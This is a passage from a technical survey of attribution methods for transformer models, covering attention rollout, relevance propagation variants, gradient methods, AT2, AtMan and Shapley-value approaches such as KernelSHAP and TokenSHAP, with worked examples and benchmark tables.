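Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that have one, and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

An example with three tokens shows this bias. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, rollout from the last token gives 0.32 to the first token, 0.24 to the second and 0.44 to the last. After twelve layers, the scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. The first token can attend only to itself, so rollout never moves its share to other tokens, and each layer adds to it. An attention sink on the first token would make the bias worse.

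Depth causes a related problem even without a mask. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed rollout as a product of matrices whose rows each add up to 1. Multiplying by such a matrix replaces each row with a weighted average of rows, which makes the rows more alike. They measured the remaining difference with the Dobrushin coefficient

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

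which is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two rows have no overlap. In the example with two tokens, the coefficients of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are 0.35 and 0.75, and the coefficient of their product is 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.26. With more tokens, the product of the layers' coefficients is an upper limit.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 medical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. In the deepest model, rollout therefore gave practically the same scores for every output position, so it could not show what any particular token had drawn on.

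The shared scores were still uneven, so a plot of them would look informative. To check the rankings, Biccari and colleagues compared them with an approximation of Shapley values. The top six measurements in the two rankings overlapped by 50% to 78% on average, depending on the depth, but the correlation across all 72 was close to zero. They present rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of predictions. They had three training runs per depth and studied only tabular data. Rows may converge at a different rate in image and language models.

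### Relevance multiplied by gradients

Rollout gives one map per image, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat it can't separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "cat". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) made the map specific to a class by replacing each attention weight with the product of its relevance and its gradient.

The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that dates from 2015 and was first used to score the pixels of an image. LRP starts with the output and divides its score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each of those shares among the inputs of the layer below, and so on. If input $j$ has the value $x_j$ and its connection to unit $i$ has the weight $w_{ji}$, the basic rule is

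$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit's value of 8, and the unit has a relevance of 4. The inputs then get relevances of 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already used LRP to find the important heads in a transformer, but it traced relevance only as far as the heads. Chefer and colleagues pass relevance through the whole network to the input. They give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0. In linear layers, they count only the non-negative products $x_j w_{ji}$.

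Two operations need special treatment because they combine two sets of computed values. The first is the residual connection, which might add 100 and −99 to get 1. If the relevance at the output is 1, the basic rule assigns 100 to one input and −99 to the other. These shares add up to the right total, but numbers this large make the calculation unstable. The second is the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, where the rule can assign the full relevance to both factors and so double the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares so that they add up to the original relevance. In the residual example, the shares become about 0.503 and 0.497.

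Every attention weight now has a relevance $R$. The method multiplies it by the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the $H$ heads and adds the identity matrix:

$$\bar{A}_b = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_{b,h}\odot R_{b,h}\right)^{+}$$

Here $b$ is the layer index, and the superscript plus sets negative values to zero. As in rollout, the method then multiplies the matrices of all layers. The map is the [CLS] row of the product, without the entry for [CLS] itself. Grad-SAM uses gradients in a similar way, but it averages over the layers and uses attention weights where Chefer and colleagues use relevance.

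Total relevance is conserved as it passes through the network, but multiplying by gradients and removing negative products breaks this conservation, so the finished map does not add up to the class score. The map also leaves out evidence against the class.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a base-sized ViT. They compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 photographs. They also ran a deletion test on the ImageNet validation images, masking from 10% to 90% of each image and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. In a second version, for which a larger area is better, they masked the least relevant pixels first.

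| Method | Overlap with outlines (%) | Area, most relevant first (%) | Area, least relevant first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| LRP, stopped at the last layer's attention | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP, continued to the input | 32.89 | 41.94 | 43.49 |

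Combining the layers contributed little to this result. When Chefer and colleagues used their relevance and gradients in the last layer alone, the overlap was still 59.93% and the area with the most relevant pixels first was 18.01%. Most of the improvement over raw attention therefore came from replacing the weights in that one layer.

The Grad-CAM figures are for one of the many adaptations that Wall and colleagues found. Chefer and colleagues used the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention as the feature map, the best option they found.

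### Gradients without attention weights

Chefer and colleagues' method is slow and needs a separate relevance rule for each kind of module. Their later, simpler version, CheferCAM, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient without computing relevance. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) drops the attention weights too and uses only the gradients.

LeGrad treats each layer as if it were the last. It averages the layer's token vectors, applies the final classifier to the average, and takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's attention weights. It sets negative gradients to zero, then averages over heads and over the tokens that attend to get one score per patch. These scores form the layer's map, and LeGrad averages the maps of all layers.

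Bousselham and colleagues compared it with other methods on a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP. One of those methods, TextSpan, compares the model's intermediate features with a text description of the class.

| Method | Overlap with outlines (%) | Area, most relevant first (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 15.06 | 96 |
| CheferCAM | 47.47 | 18.66 | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 36.52 | 108 |
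| Raw attention | 43.83 | 20.23 | not reported |
| Attention rollout | 40.64 | 23.03 | not reported |
| TextSpan | 40.26 | 15.10 | 3.8 |

LeGrad had by far the best overlap, but it only matched TextSpan on the masking test. Its main practical advantage over relevance methods is speed, since LRP processed only 4 images per second.

LeGrad's maps need careful reading, because the gradient for an attention weight doesn't show how large that weight was. Suppose two patches have the same value vector, but a token gives one a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.001. The gradients for the two weights are equal, so LeGrad gives both patches the same score from that token, although the second patch contributed almost nothing.

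LeGrad has an advantage with patches that attract attention whatever the class. Bousselham and colleagues observed that these patches produce bright spots in CheferCAM's maps but stay mostly dark in LeGrad's, because their gradients are small. A second limitation of LeGrad is that it partly explains scores that played no role in the prediction, since the model never classifies the average of its intermediate tokens.

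The table also shows that rollout did worse than raw attention on both measures, whereas Chefer and colleagues had found the opposite. On the masking test, rollout's area exceeded raw attention's by 2.8 points on this model and by 17.5 points on the largest, a ViT-BigG/14. That fits Biccari and colleagues' analysis, since larger models generally have more layers, although the gap didn't grow steadily across the four sizes.

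Bousselham and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the token vectors of layer 8, which they had found to work best, and it beat rollout on overlap but lost on masking. In *GMAR*, Jo, Jang and Park (2025) trained a large ViT further on small photographs, and Grad-CAM beat rollout on three of four tests, including deletion (10.09 against 12.17, where lower is better). In the wafer-map study, rollout did far better than Grad-CAM, whose map was probably blank. So neither method was consistently better across these models, tests and adaptations.

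GMAR is a small change to rollout that weights each head by the size of its gradients for the predicted class before averaging the heads. This requires one backward pass. Its deletion score was 10.62 or 10.64, depending on how it measured gradient size, which is better than plain rollout's score but worse than Grad-CAM's. Because GMAR ignores the sign of the gradients, a head that lowers the class score can receive as much weight as one that raises it.

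### Relevance in language models

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) returns to LRP's original aim of dividing one output score among the inputs. For the prompt "The capital of France is", that score would be the logit for "Paris". Linear layers follow the usual LRP rule, but attention needs two additional rules.

AttnLRP's first rule applies where attention weights multiply value vectors, and it splits the relevance of the product equally between the two. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the result has a relevance of 2, the weight and the value each get 1. The value's share goes back to the token that supplied it.

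The second rule passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the scores that produced the weights, and from there to the queries and keys. If $x_i$ is a score before the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_{s_i}$ that weight's relevance, the rule is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that multiplying each score by its gradient gives the same formula. Raising one score lowers all the other weights, and the subtraction accounts for this.

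An alternative is to treat the attention weights as constants. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes one such method, CP-LRP, which passes no relevance through the weights. Suppose "capital" matters only because it makes the final position attend to "France". With constant weights, "France" gets credit for what it supplied, but "capital" gets none for directing attention there. AttnLRP can credit both, but treating the weights as constants is simpler and avoids a difficulty with the softmax rule.

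That difficulty is that adding the same constant to every score changes the relevances the rule assigns but not the model's output. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second 0, the rule gives the scores relevances of 0.27 and 0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the relevances become 0.54 and −0.27. Two models with identical outputs could therefore get different attributions. In both cases the relevances add up to 0.27, so most of the original relevance doesn't reach the scores.

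*AttnLRP* reports that the method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, because its rules only change how gradients pass through the non-linear parts of the network. Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) still uses it as one of the baselines for methods that attribute a language model's output to its heads and neurons.

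New architectures are harder to support because their components can need new rules for propagating relevance. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main sources of unreliable explanations, and each needs a suitable rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that the number of module types is unlimited, so its method, DynamicLRP, defines rules for basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead. Any module built from supported operations then works without a new rule. For multimodal models, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes relevance back from the predictions to image and text tokens together.

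### The relevance of positions

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier versions of LRP lose the relevance of the position vector that many transformers add to a token's content. Suppose one number in the starting vector is 4, of which 3 comes from the content and 1 from the position. A relevance of 4 should then divide into 3 for the content and 1 for the position, but a method that scores only the content leaves out the 1.

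Llama models encode position differently, by rotating the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues' method, PA-LRP, collects relevance for these rotations in each layer, then adds the positive parts to the positive relevance of the token's content. This gives one score per token and takes about as much computation as a backward pass.

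PA-LRP's improvements over AttnLRP were small. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, a perturbation score (higher is better) rose from 0.365 to 0.377. For next-token prediction, it rose from 0.559 to 0.562. On DeiT image classifiers, PA-LRP improved the overlap with object outlines for all three model sizes, but it did worse than AttnLRP in three of the six comparisons that masked the most relevant pixels first.

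Position relevance alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, higher than AttnLRP with content alone. Bakish and colleagues conclude that positions hold much of the signal. The test may instead be poor at separating the methods, since a score that ignores the words' content did about as well as one that uses it. The combined score is also harder to interpret, because a high value for "not" could mean that the model used the word itself or its position.

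### Learning which heads to trust

All of these methods use a fixed formula to combine heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to rely on each head by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect. Their method, AT2, scores a word or sentence $s$ in the input as

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the generated text gives to $s$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, averaged over the generated tokens, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the learned coefficient for that head.

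Suppose one head gives sentence A an attention of 0.6 and sentence B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Plain averaging scores both sentences 0.35. If the experiments show that only the first head's attention predicts the effect of removing a sentence, its coefficient might be 1 and the other's 0, which would make the scores 0.6 and 0.1. Training could also give low coefficients to heads that mostly attend to an attention sink.

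To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, hiding each token with probability one half. They measured how likely the model was to produce its original response for each version. They chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with those likelihoods. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once for each model.

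After that, computing a new attribution is very fast. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when AT2 had to recompute attention weights that the model's code had not stored. The usual alternative fits a new linear model to each text, which takes at least 32 forward passes for similar quality.

AT2 did about as well as this many-pass alternative, and consistently better than gradients or averaged attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini answering from a supplied text, and on a reasoning model whose answers they traced to its own chain of thought. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so averaging had hidden useful information in the individual heads. Coefficients learned from general examples worked almost as well as ones learned on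 the task itself.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve a model's answers on HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they chose the passages with averaged attention or with a separate linear model fitted to 32 passes.

AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removing tokens, which is also what the tests measure. Its scores therefore predict those effects well, but they don't trace the model's calculation. AT2 uses only direct attention from the response to each part of the input. If "France" influences the answer through another word's vector, its score reflects that influence only to the extent that direct attention correlates with it. AT2 also gives each attention head the same coefficient for every text, so a head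 useful for copying numbers keeps its weight when the task is to judge an opinion.

### Suppressing attention to a token

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) test one token at a time by reducing its attention scores in every head and layer and measuring how much the model's loss for a chosen output increases. The loss is low when the model assigns the output a high probability. For "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the original loss for "fries" was 1.72, and suppressing "burgers" gave the highest value of any word, 14.2.

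AtMan multiplies the attention scores by a fixed factor before the softmax. Deiseroth and colleagues set this factor to 0.1 after trying several values, and found that this worked better than hiding a token completely. But the published formula reduces attention reliably only when a score is positive. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and −5, so the second has a weight of 0.007. Multiplying −5 by 0.1 gives −0.5, which raises the second token's weight to 0.38 instead of lowering it.

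AtMan needs no backward pass, so it uses little more memory than ordinary text generation. In Deiseroth and colleagues' tests, Chefer and colleagues' method needed more than twice as much memory and exceeded the 80-gigabyte limit on a model with 34 billion parameters. AtMan is slower, however, because it needs one forward pass for each token it scores. For an image of 144 tokens, it took 1 to 3 seconds of computation, roughly ten times as long as Chefer and colleagues' method. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait, and suppressing whole paragraphs instead of single tokens reduces the number of passes.

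Deiseroth and colleagues compared the maps with marked answers in text and object outlines in photographs, which measures plausibility. On text, AtMan's average precision was 73.7%, against 72.7% for Chefer and colleagues' method. On images, AtMan reached 65.5%, Chefer and colleagues' method 58.3%, and Grad-CAM 55.2%.

Suppressing one token also fails when others contain the same information. A panda in an image covers many patches, so hiding one barely changes the prediction. For images, AtMan therefore suppresses similar patches together, using a threshold of 0.7 on the cosine similarity of their starting vectors. This helps with neighbouring patches of fur, but not with two differently worded sentences that both contain the answer, because their starting vectors may have little in common. Suppressing either sentence leaves the other available, so both can score close to zero even though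 the model needed one of them.

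## Shapley values for text: definition, choices and cost

Suppressing one sentence at a time, as AtMan does, can miss the importance of two sentences that both contain the answer. The Shapley value corrects this by also measuring what each sentence adds when the other is absent. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In model explanation, the members are parts of the input and the winnings are the model's score.

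### The average over all orders

The calculation starts from a payoff function, $v$, which gives the model's score when only a chosen subset of the parts is present. The parts are added one at a time, starting from none, and each gets credit for the change in score when it is added. That change depends on which parts are already present, so a part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

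For example, a sentiment model might output −2 for the phrase "not good", −1 for "not" alone, +2 for "good" alone and 0 with neither word.

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −1 − 0 = −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| "good" first | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | −2.5 | +0.5 |

The two values add up to −2, the score of the whole phrase. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time, would give −4 for "not" and −1 for "good". Those add up to −5 and make "good" look like a negative word. The Shapley value of +0.5 for "good" is the average of its effect alone (+2) and its effect when "not" is present (−1).

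For $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts and $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out part $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. With three parts, $i$ comes first in two of the six orders, so the empty subset has a weight of 1/3.

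Now suppose the payoff is 1 if at least one of the two sentences with the answer is present, and 0 otherwise. Whichever sentence is added first gets the full point, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, while leave-one-out gives both 0. If the payoff is 1 only when both sentences are present, leave-one-out gives each of them 1, which adds up to twice the payoff, while the Shapley values are still 0.5 each.

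Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties, which *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) restates for text models. The values add up to the payoff with all parts minus the payoff with none (efficiency). Two parts that have the same effect on every subset get the same value (symmetry). A part that never changes the payoff gets zero (the null-player property). If a payoff is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two (linearity).

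These properties guarantee a consistent division of the payoff, but they don't determine what the payoff should be. Choosing it is most of the difficulty in applying Shapley values to language models.

### Why the method works with any architecture

Calculating Shapley values requires a way to remove parts of the input and a number that describes the output. The formula doesn't use layers, gradients or attention, so the same procedure works for a convolutional network, a transformer or a Mamba model. Of Grad-CAM's four premises, only the need for one output and a fixed set of parts still applies.

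The method also works on closed models, where users have no access to weights or gradients. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) present this as one of its main advantages in *TokenSHAP*. However, the available outputs limit the choice of payoff. If a company's interface returns only text, a user can't measure the probability of an answer and has to turn the text into a number some other way.

Because of this independence, a Shapley value can't show how the model produced an output, only how the output changes when parts of the text are removed. Two models that give the same outputs for every subset of those parts get identical values, even if they work differently internally.

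### Choosing the parts

The parts can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) describes SyntaxSHAP as scoring larger grammatical units instead of single tokens. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a study of how an irrelevant number biases a model's estimates, divides each prompt into four fields.

Larger parts take less computation to test and are often easier to interpret, but how the text is divided affects the Shapley values. Suppose an answer depends on three facts, and the payoff is 1 only when all three are present. If each fact is a separate part, each gets 1/3. If the first two facts form one sentence that we treat as a single part, that sentence gets 1/2, not the 2/3 its facts got separately. So adding up the values of a sentence's words doesn't generally give the value of the sentence.

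### Choosing the payoff

For a classifier or a single predicted token, the payoff can be a logit or a probability. A whole answer leaves two main options.

The first is to keep the original answer fixed, as DeltaTrace does, and measure the probability the model assigns to it after each removal. The answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so by linearity a prompt word's value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the separate tokens. Hundreds of explanations can therefore be combined without an extra rule, as long as the earlier part of the answer is also kept fixed for each token. However, the score depends on the answer's exact wording. After a sentence is removed from the prompt, the model might give the same answer in other words, and the probability of the original text would still fall.

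The second option is to have the model write a new answer for each subset and compare it with the original. This works on closed models, but the comparison can miss a change in meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share four words, so their cosine similarity based on word counts is 0.89 out of a possible 1. An input word that reversed the medical advice could therefore get a low score. Writing a new answer also takes longer than computing the probability of an existing one.

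Some questions need a different payoff, such as a model's accuracy on a task, which *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses to measure how 100 adjectives in the prompt affect performance. The resulting Shapley values describe an adjective's general effect, not its part in any one answer.

### Choosing how to remove a part

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it, which shortens the prompt and shifts the positions of all later words. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "good" leaves "The film was not", and many subsets of the words are even less natural.

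Other methods keep the text the same length. In its tests of the ordinary Shapley value, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) replaces missing words with BERT's mask token in one task and with a space in another. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats a missing word as unknown, so it could be anything in the vocabulary. Chen and Guo use neutral replacements, such as "financial statement" for "earnings".

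The replacement determines what a word's Shapley value measures. If "strong" in "strong earnings" is deleted, its value measures the effect of adding praise, but if it is replaced with "weak", its value measures the usually larger difference between praise and criticism. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reports that the replacement also affects how faithful the values are for BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. All of these replacement methods can create inputs unlike the model's training data.

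A language model still writes something when given an empty prompt, so *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures that prompt's payoff instead of assuming it is zero.

### The number of model calls

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every subset. With 20 parts there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 subsets, which would take 12 days at one model call per second. Each extra part doubles the time. A program that doesn't store its results calls the model again whenever the same subset appears in the formula for another part, which brings the total for 20 parts to about 21 million calls.

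Leave-one-out needs far fewer model calls, one for each part and one for the full prompt. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, consider even this too much computation for long texts while a service is answering users. They see attribution methods that need repeated model runs as better suited to offline analysis. *AttriBoT* (2024) further reduces the computation leave-one-out needs, for example by running a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins gave less faithful scores.

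Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added. For each sampled order, it adds the parts one by one and records how much each changes the payoff. A part's score is its average change across these orders, so each pass updates the scores of all parts. The changes within an order add up to the difference in payoff between the full and the empty prompt, so the scores do too.

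A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 model calls per order, so 100 orders take about 100,000 calls, or 28 hours at one call per second. In "not good", "not" gets a credit of −1 or −4, depending on the order, so an average over 100 random orders would still typically be off by about 0.15. Halving that error would take 400 orders.

### KernelSHAP and grouping

KernelSHAP estimates all the values at once by fitting a linear model to the payoffs of sampled subsets. It looks for the values $\phi_i$ that minimise

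$$\sum_S w(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to the condition that they add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The sum leaves out the empty and the full subset, which the condition already covers.

For "not good", the remaining subsets are the single words "not", with a payoff of −1, and "good", with a payoff of +2. These payoffs add up to +1, but the condition requires a sum of −2. Both subsets have the same weight, so the best fit splits the difference of −3 equally, subtracting 1.5 from each payoff. This gives −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", which are the exact Shapley values.

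The weights make this work for any number of parts. They are largest for very small and very large subsets. With ten parts, a subset of one part has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The result is exact if the fit includes every subset, but in practice the fit uses a sample of them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the resulting scores for text classifiers are highly sensitive to the random seed, so two runs of the same program on the same text can highlight different words.

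Grouping reduces the number of parts instead. If the 1,000 tokens form ten paragraphs, an exact calculation takes 1,024 calls, about a hundredth as many as 100 sampled orders of the tokens, but each score covers a whole paragraph. A program can start with paragraphs and then divide only those with high scores, although a paragraph whose sentences have opposite effects may score close to zero and so not be divided.

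### Learning to predict the values

A third way to save time is to train a second network that predicts the values. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Their method, ViT-Shapley, scores all 196 patches of an image in one pass. They found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to produce stable values for a single prediction.

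Covert and colleagues remove patches by masking them in every attention layer, much as a causal mask hides later tokens. A standard ViT is not trained on images with missing patches, so they trained a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's prediction for the whole image from randomly chosen patches. The best such copy would output the original's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches. The payoff is the probability that the trained copy assigns to the class.

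The second network, called the explainer, then learns from the same kind of objective as KernelSHAP. For each training image, it outputs 196 values, one per patch. The program draws a random subset of patches, compares the sum of their values with the actual change in the payoff, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. A final correction makes the values add up to the right total. Training never uses true Shapley values, which would take too much computation.

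Covert and colleagues proved that the average error has an upper limit:

$$\text{average error}\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of patches, $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact values. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.9. The proof shows that lowering the loss brings the explainer closer to the exact values. It doesn't give the error of a particular explainer, because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is generally unknown. The average error over many images is also a poor guide to the error on any one of them.

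ViT-Shapley performed best overall on three image datasets in a comparison that included Grad-CAM, attention rollout and LRP. Like AT2, it was trained to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, which deletion tests also measure. Its values describe the retrained copy of the classifier, so they apply to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP was an early attempt to apply Shapley values to generated text. It deletes words or tokens from a prompt, reruns the model, and compares each new answer with the original. It measures their similarity with TF-IDF cosine similarity, which counts shared words and gives rarer words more weight. A word's score is the average similarity for the tested prompts that contain it, minus the average for those that don't.

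If every subset is equally likely, this difference of averages estimates the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power that gives all subsets the same weight, rather than the Shapley value. Wang and Jia (2022) study the same formula in *Data Banzhaf* as a way to value training data, and prove that no way of drawing the subsets turns the difference into the Shapley value. The two measures agree for two parts, so "not good" would still get −2.5 and +0.5. But if an answer needs all of ten parts, each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, or about 0.002. Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the payoff.

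TokenSHAP's subsets aren't equally likely either, because it always includes the prompts that lack exactly one word. If it tests only those prompts, its scores rank the words in the same order as leave-one-out.

The Banzhaf value has an advantage when payoffs are noisy, as they are when a model samples its answers. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) notes that the Shapley value gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, so noise in those few payoffs has a large effect. Wang and Jia valued 20 training images five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values and 0.038 for Shapley values. *Anchors in the Machine* explicitly uses Banzhaf values and computes them exactly, which takes only 16 subsets for its four prompt fields.

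Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words got lower scores than the original ones. On average, the original words scored higher by 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so their gap must come from chance or from the way the test was set up. More than half of TokenSHAP's gap could come from the same source. An inserted word may also change the model's answer, in which case a faithful method should give it a high score.

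They also compared sampled scores with scores from all subsets. Accuracy clearly improved once the sample contained at least 40% of the subsets. For a prompt of 20 words, that is about 419,000 model calls, so sampling this many subsets is impractical for all but very short prompts.

### What random answers do to the axioms

Naudot and colleagues examined which properties of Shapley values still hold when a model's answers vary from run to run. They compared four procedures: exact Shapley values with a new answer each time a subset is needed, exact values with stored answers, a sliding window, and leave-one-out. They left out linearity, which has no role in their calculations.

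| Procedure | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency fails because payoffs no longer cancel. For "not good", the calculation adds the payoff of "not" alone when "not" arrives first, and subtracts it when "good" arrives after "not". Suppose the model returns −1 the first time and −0.6 the second. The value of "not" is still −2.5, but the value of "good" falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the total is −2.2 instead of −2.

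The "yes" entries for new answers are weaker than they look. Naudot and colleagues prove that a part gets zero if adding it never changes the measured payoff. With random answers, the measured payoff will nearly always change a little, even if the part has no effect on the model, so an irrelevant word will usually get a small non-zero value.

Storing one answer per subset restores all three properties and reduces the number of calls to $2^n$. But each stored answer is still random, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore the efficiency property if the program computes a new average each time it evaluates a subset. Storing the averages would do both, but would take several times as many calls as storing single answers.

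The sliding window is a compromise that reduces the number of model calls. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts while keeping all the others in the prompt, then moves along by one part, repeats the calculation and averages the results. With 20 parts and a window of three, there are 18 window positions with 8 subsets each, so it takes at most 18 × 8 = 144 calls.

Suppose an answer needs the first three of four sentences. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each of those three and 0 for the fourth. A window of two sentences gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, which total 1.75 instead of 1. The third sentence gets more than the first only because it shares a window with the irrelevant fourth. Naudot and colleagues' own counterexample mistakenly leaves out the sentences outside the window, but their conclusion is correct.

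Naudot and colleagues illustrated the procedures with GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a likely disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. Each symptom was a part, and the payoff was the similarity between the new and the original answer, computed from vectors produced by a small language model. Stored answers gave the most stable match with the standard calculation, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the sliding window fell in between. The standard calculation used new random answers each time, so the reference itself was noisy. They tested only one model and present the experiment as an illustration of their theory.

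### Exact values for a stand-in

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For each token in a supplied text, it stores a vector that represents the words before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for the words before the answer token. It then predicts the next token by a vote among the corresponding tokens in the supplied text. The payoff is 1 if the prediction matches the token in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

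Computing exact Shapley values for this predictor takes time proportional to the square of the number of tokens. If the predictor bases its prediction on only the closest passage, as in all of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the time is proportional to the number of tokens.

Suppose the answer is "Paris". The closest stored passage was followed by "Paris", the second closest by "Rome" and the third closest by "Paris". A subset of these passages has a payoff of 1 if its closest passage was followed by "Paris", and 0 otherwise. The passages' Shapley values, from closest to third closest, are 0.83, −0.17 and 0.33, which add up to 1 before rounding. The "Rome" passage gets a negative value because adding it to a subset that contains only the third passage lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.

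These values are exact for the vote, but the method never runs the language model with part of the text removed. If the model's training alone led it to answer that Paris is the capital of France, and the supplied text had no effect, the first passage would still get 0.83. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies the method to vectors from the language model's final layer, which ties it more closely to the model, but the payoff is still the outcome of a vote.

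Xiao and colleagues mostly tested whether the method finds the passage people had marked as the source of a key word. On QuoteSum, a set of questions with several source passages, it was right for 92.5% of examples with Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for matching the model's internal vectors directly. This is good evidence that the method finds supporting passages, which is useful for checking an answer, but it doesn't show that the model relied on them.

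### Financial text

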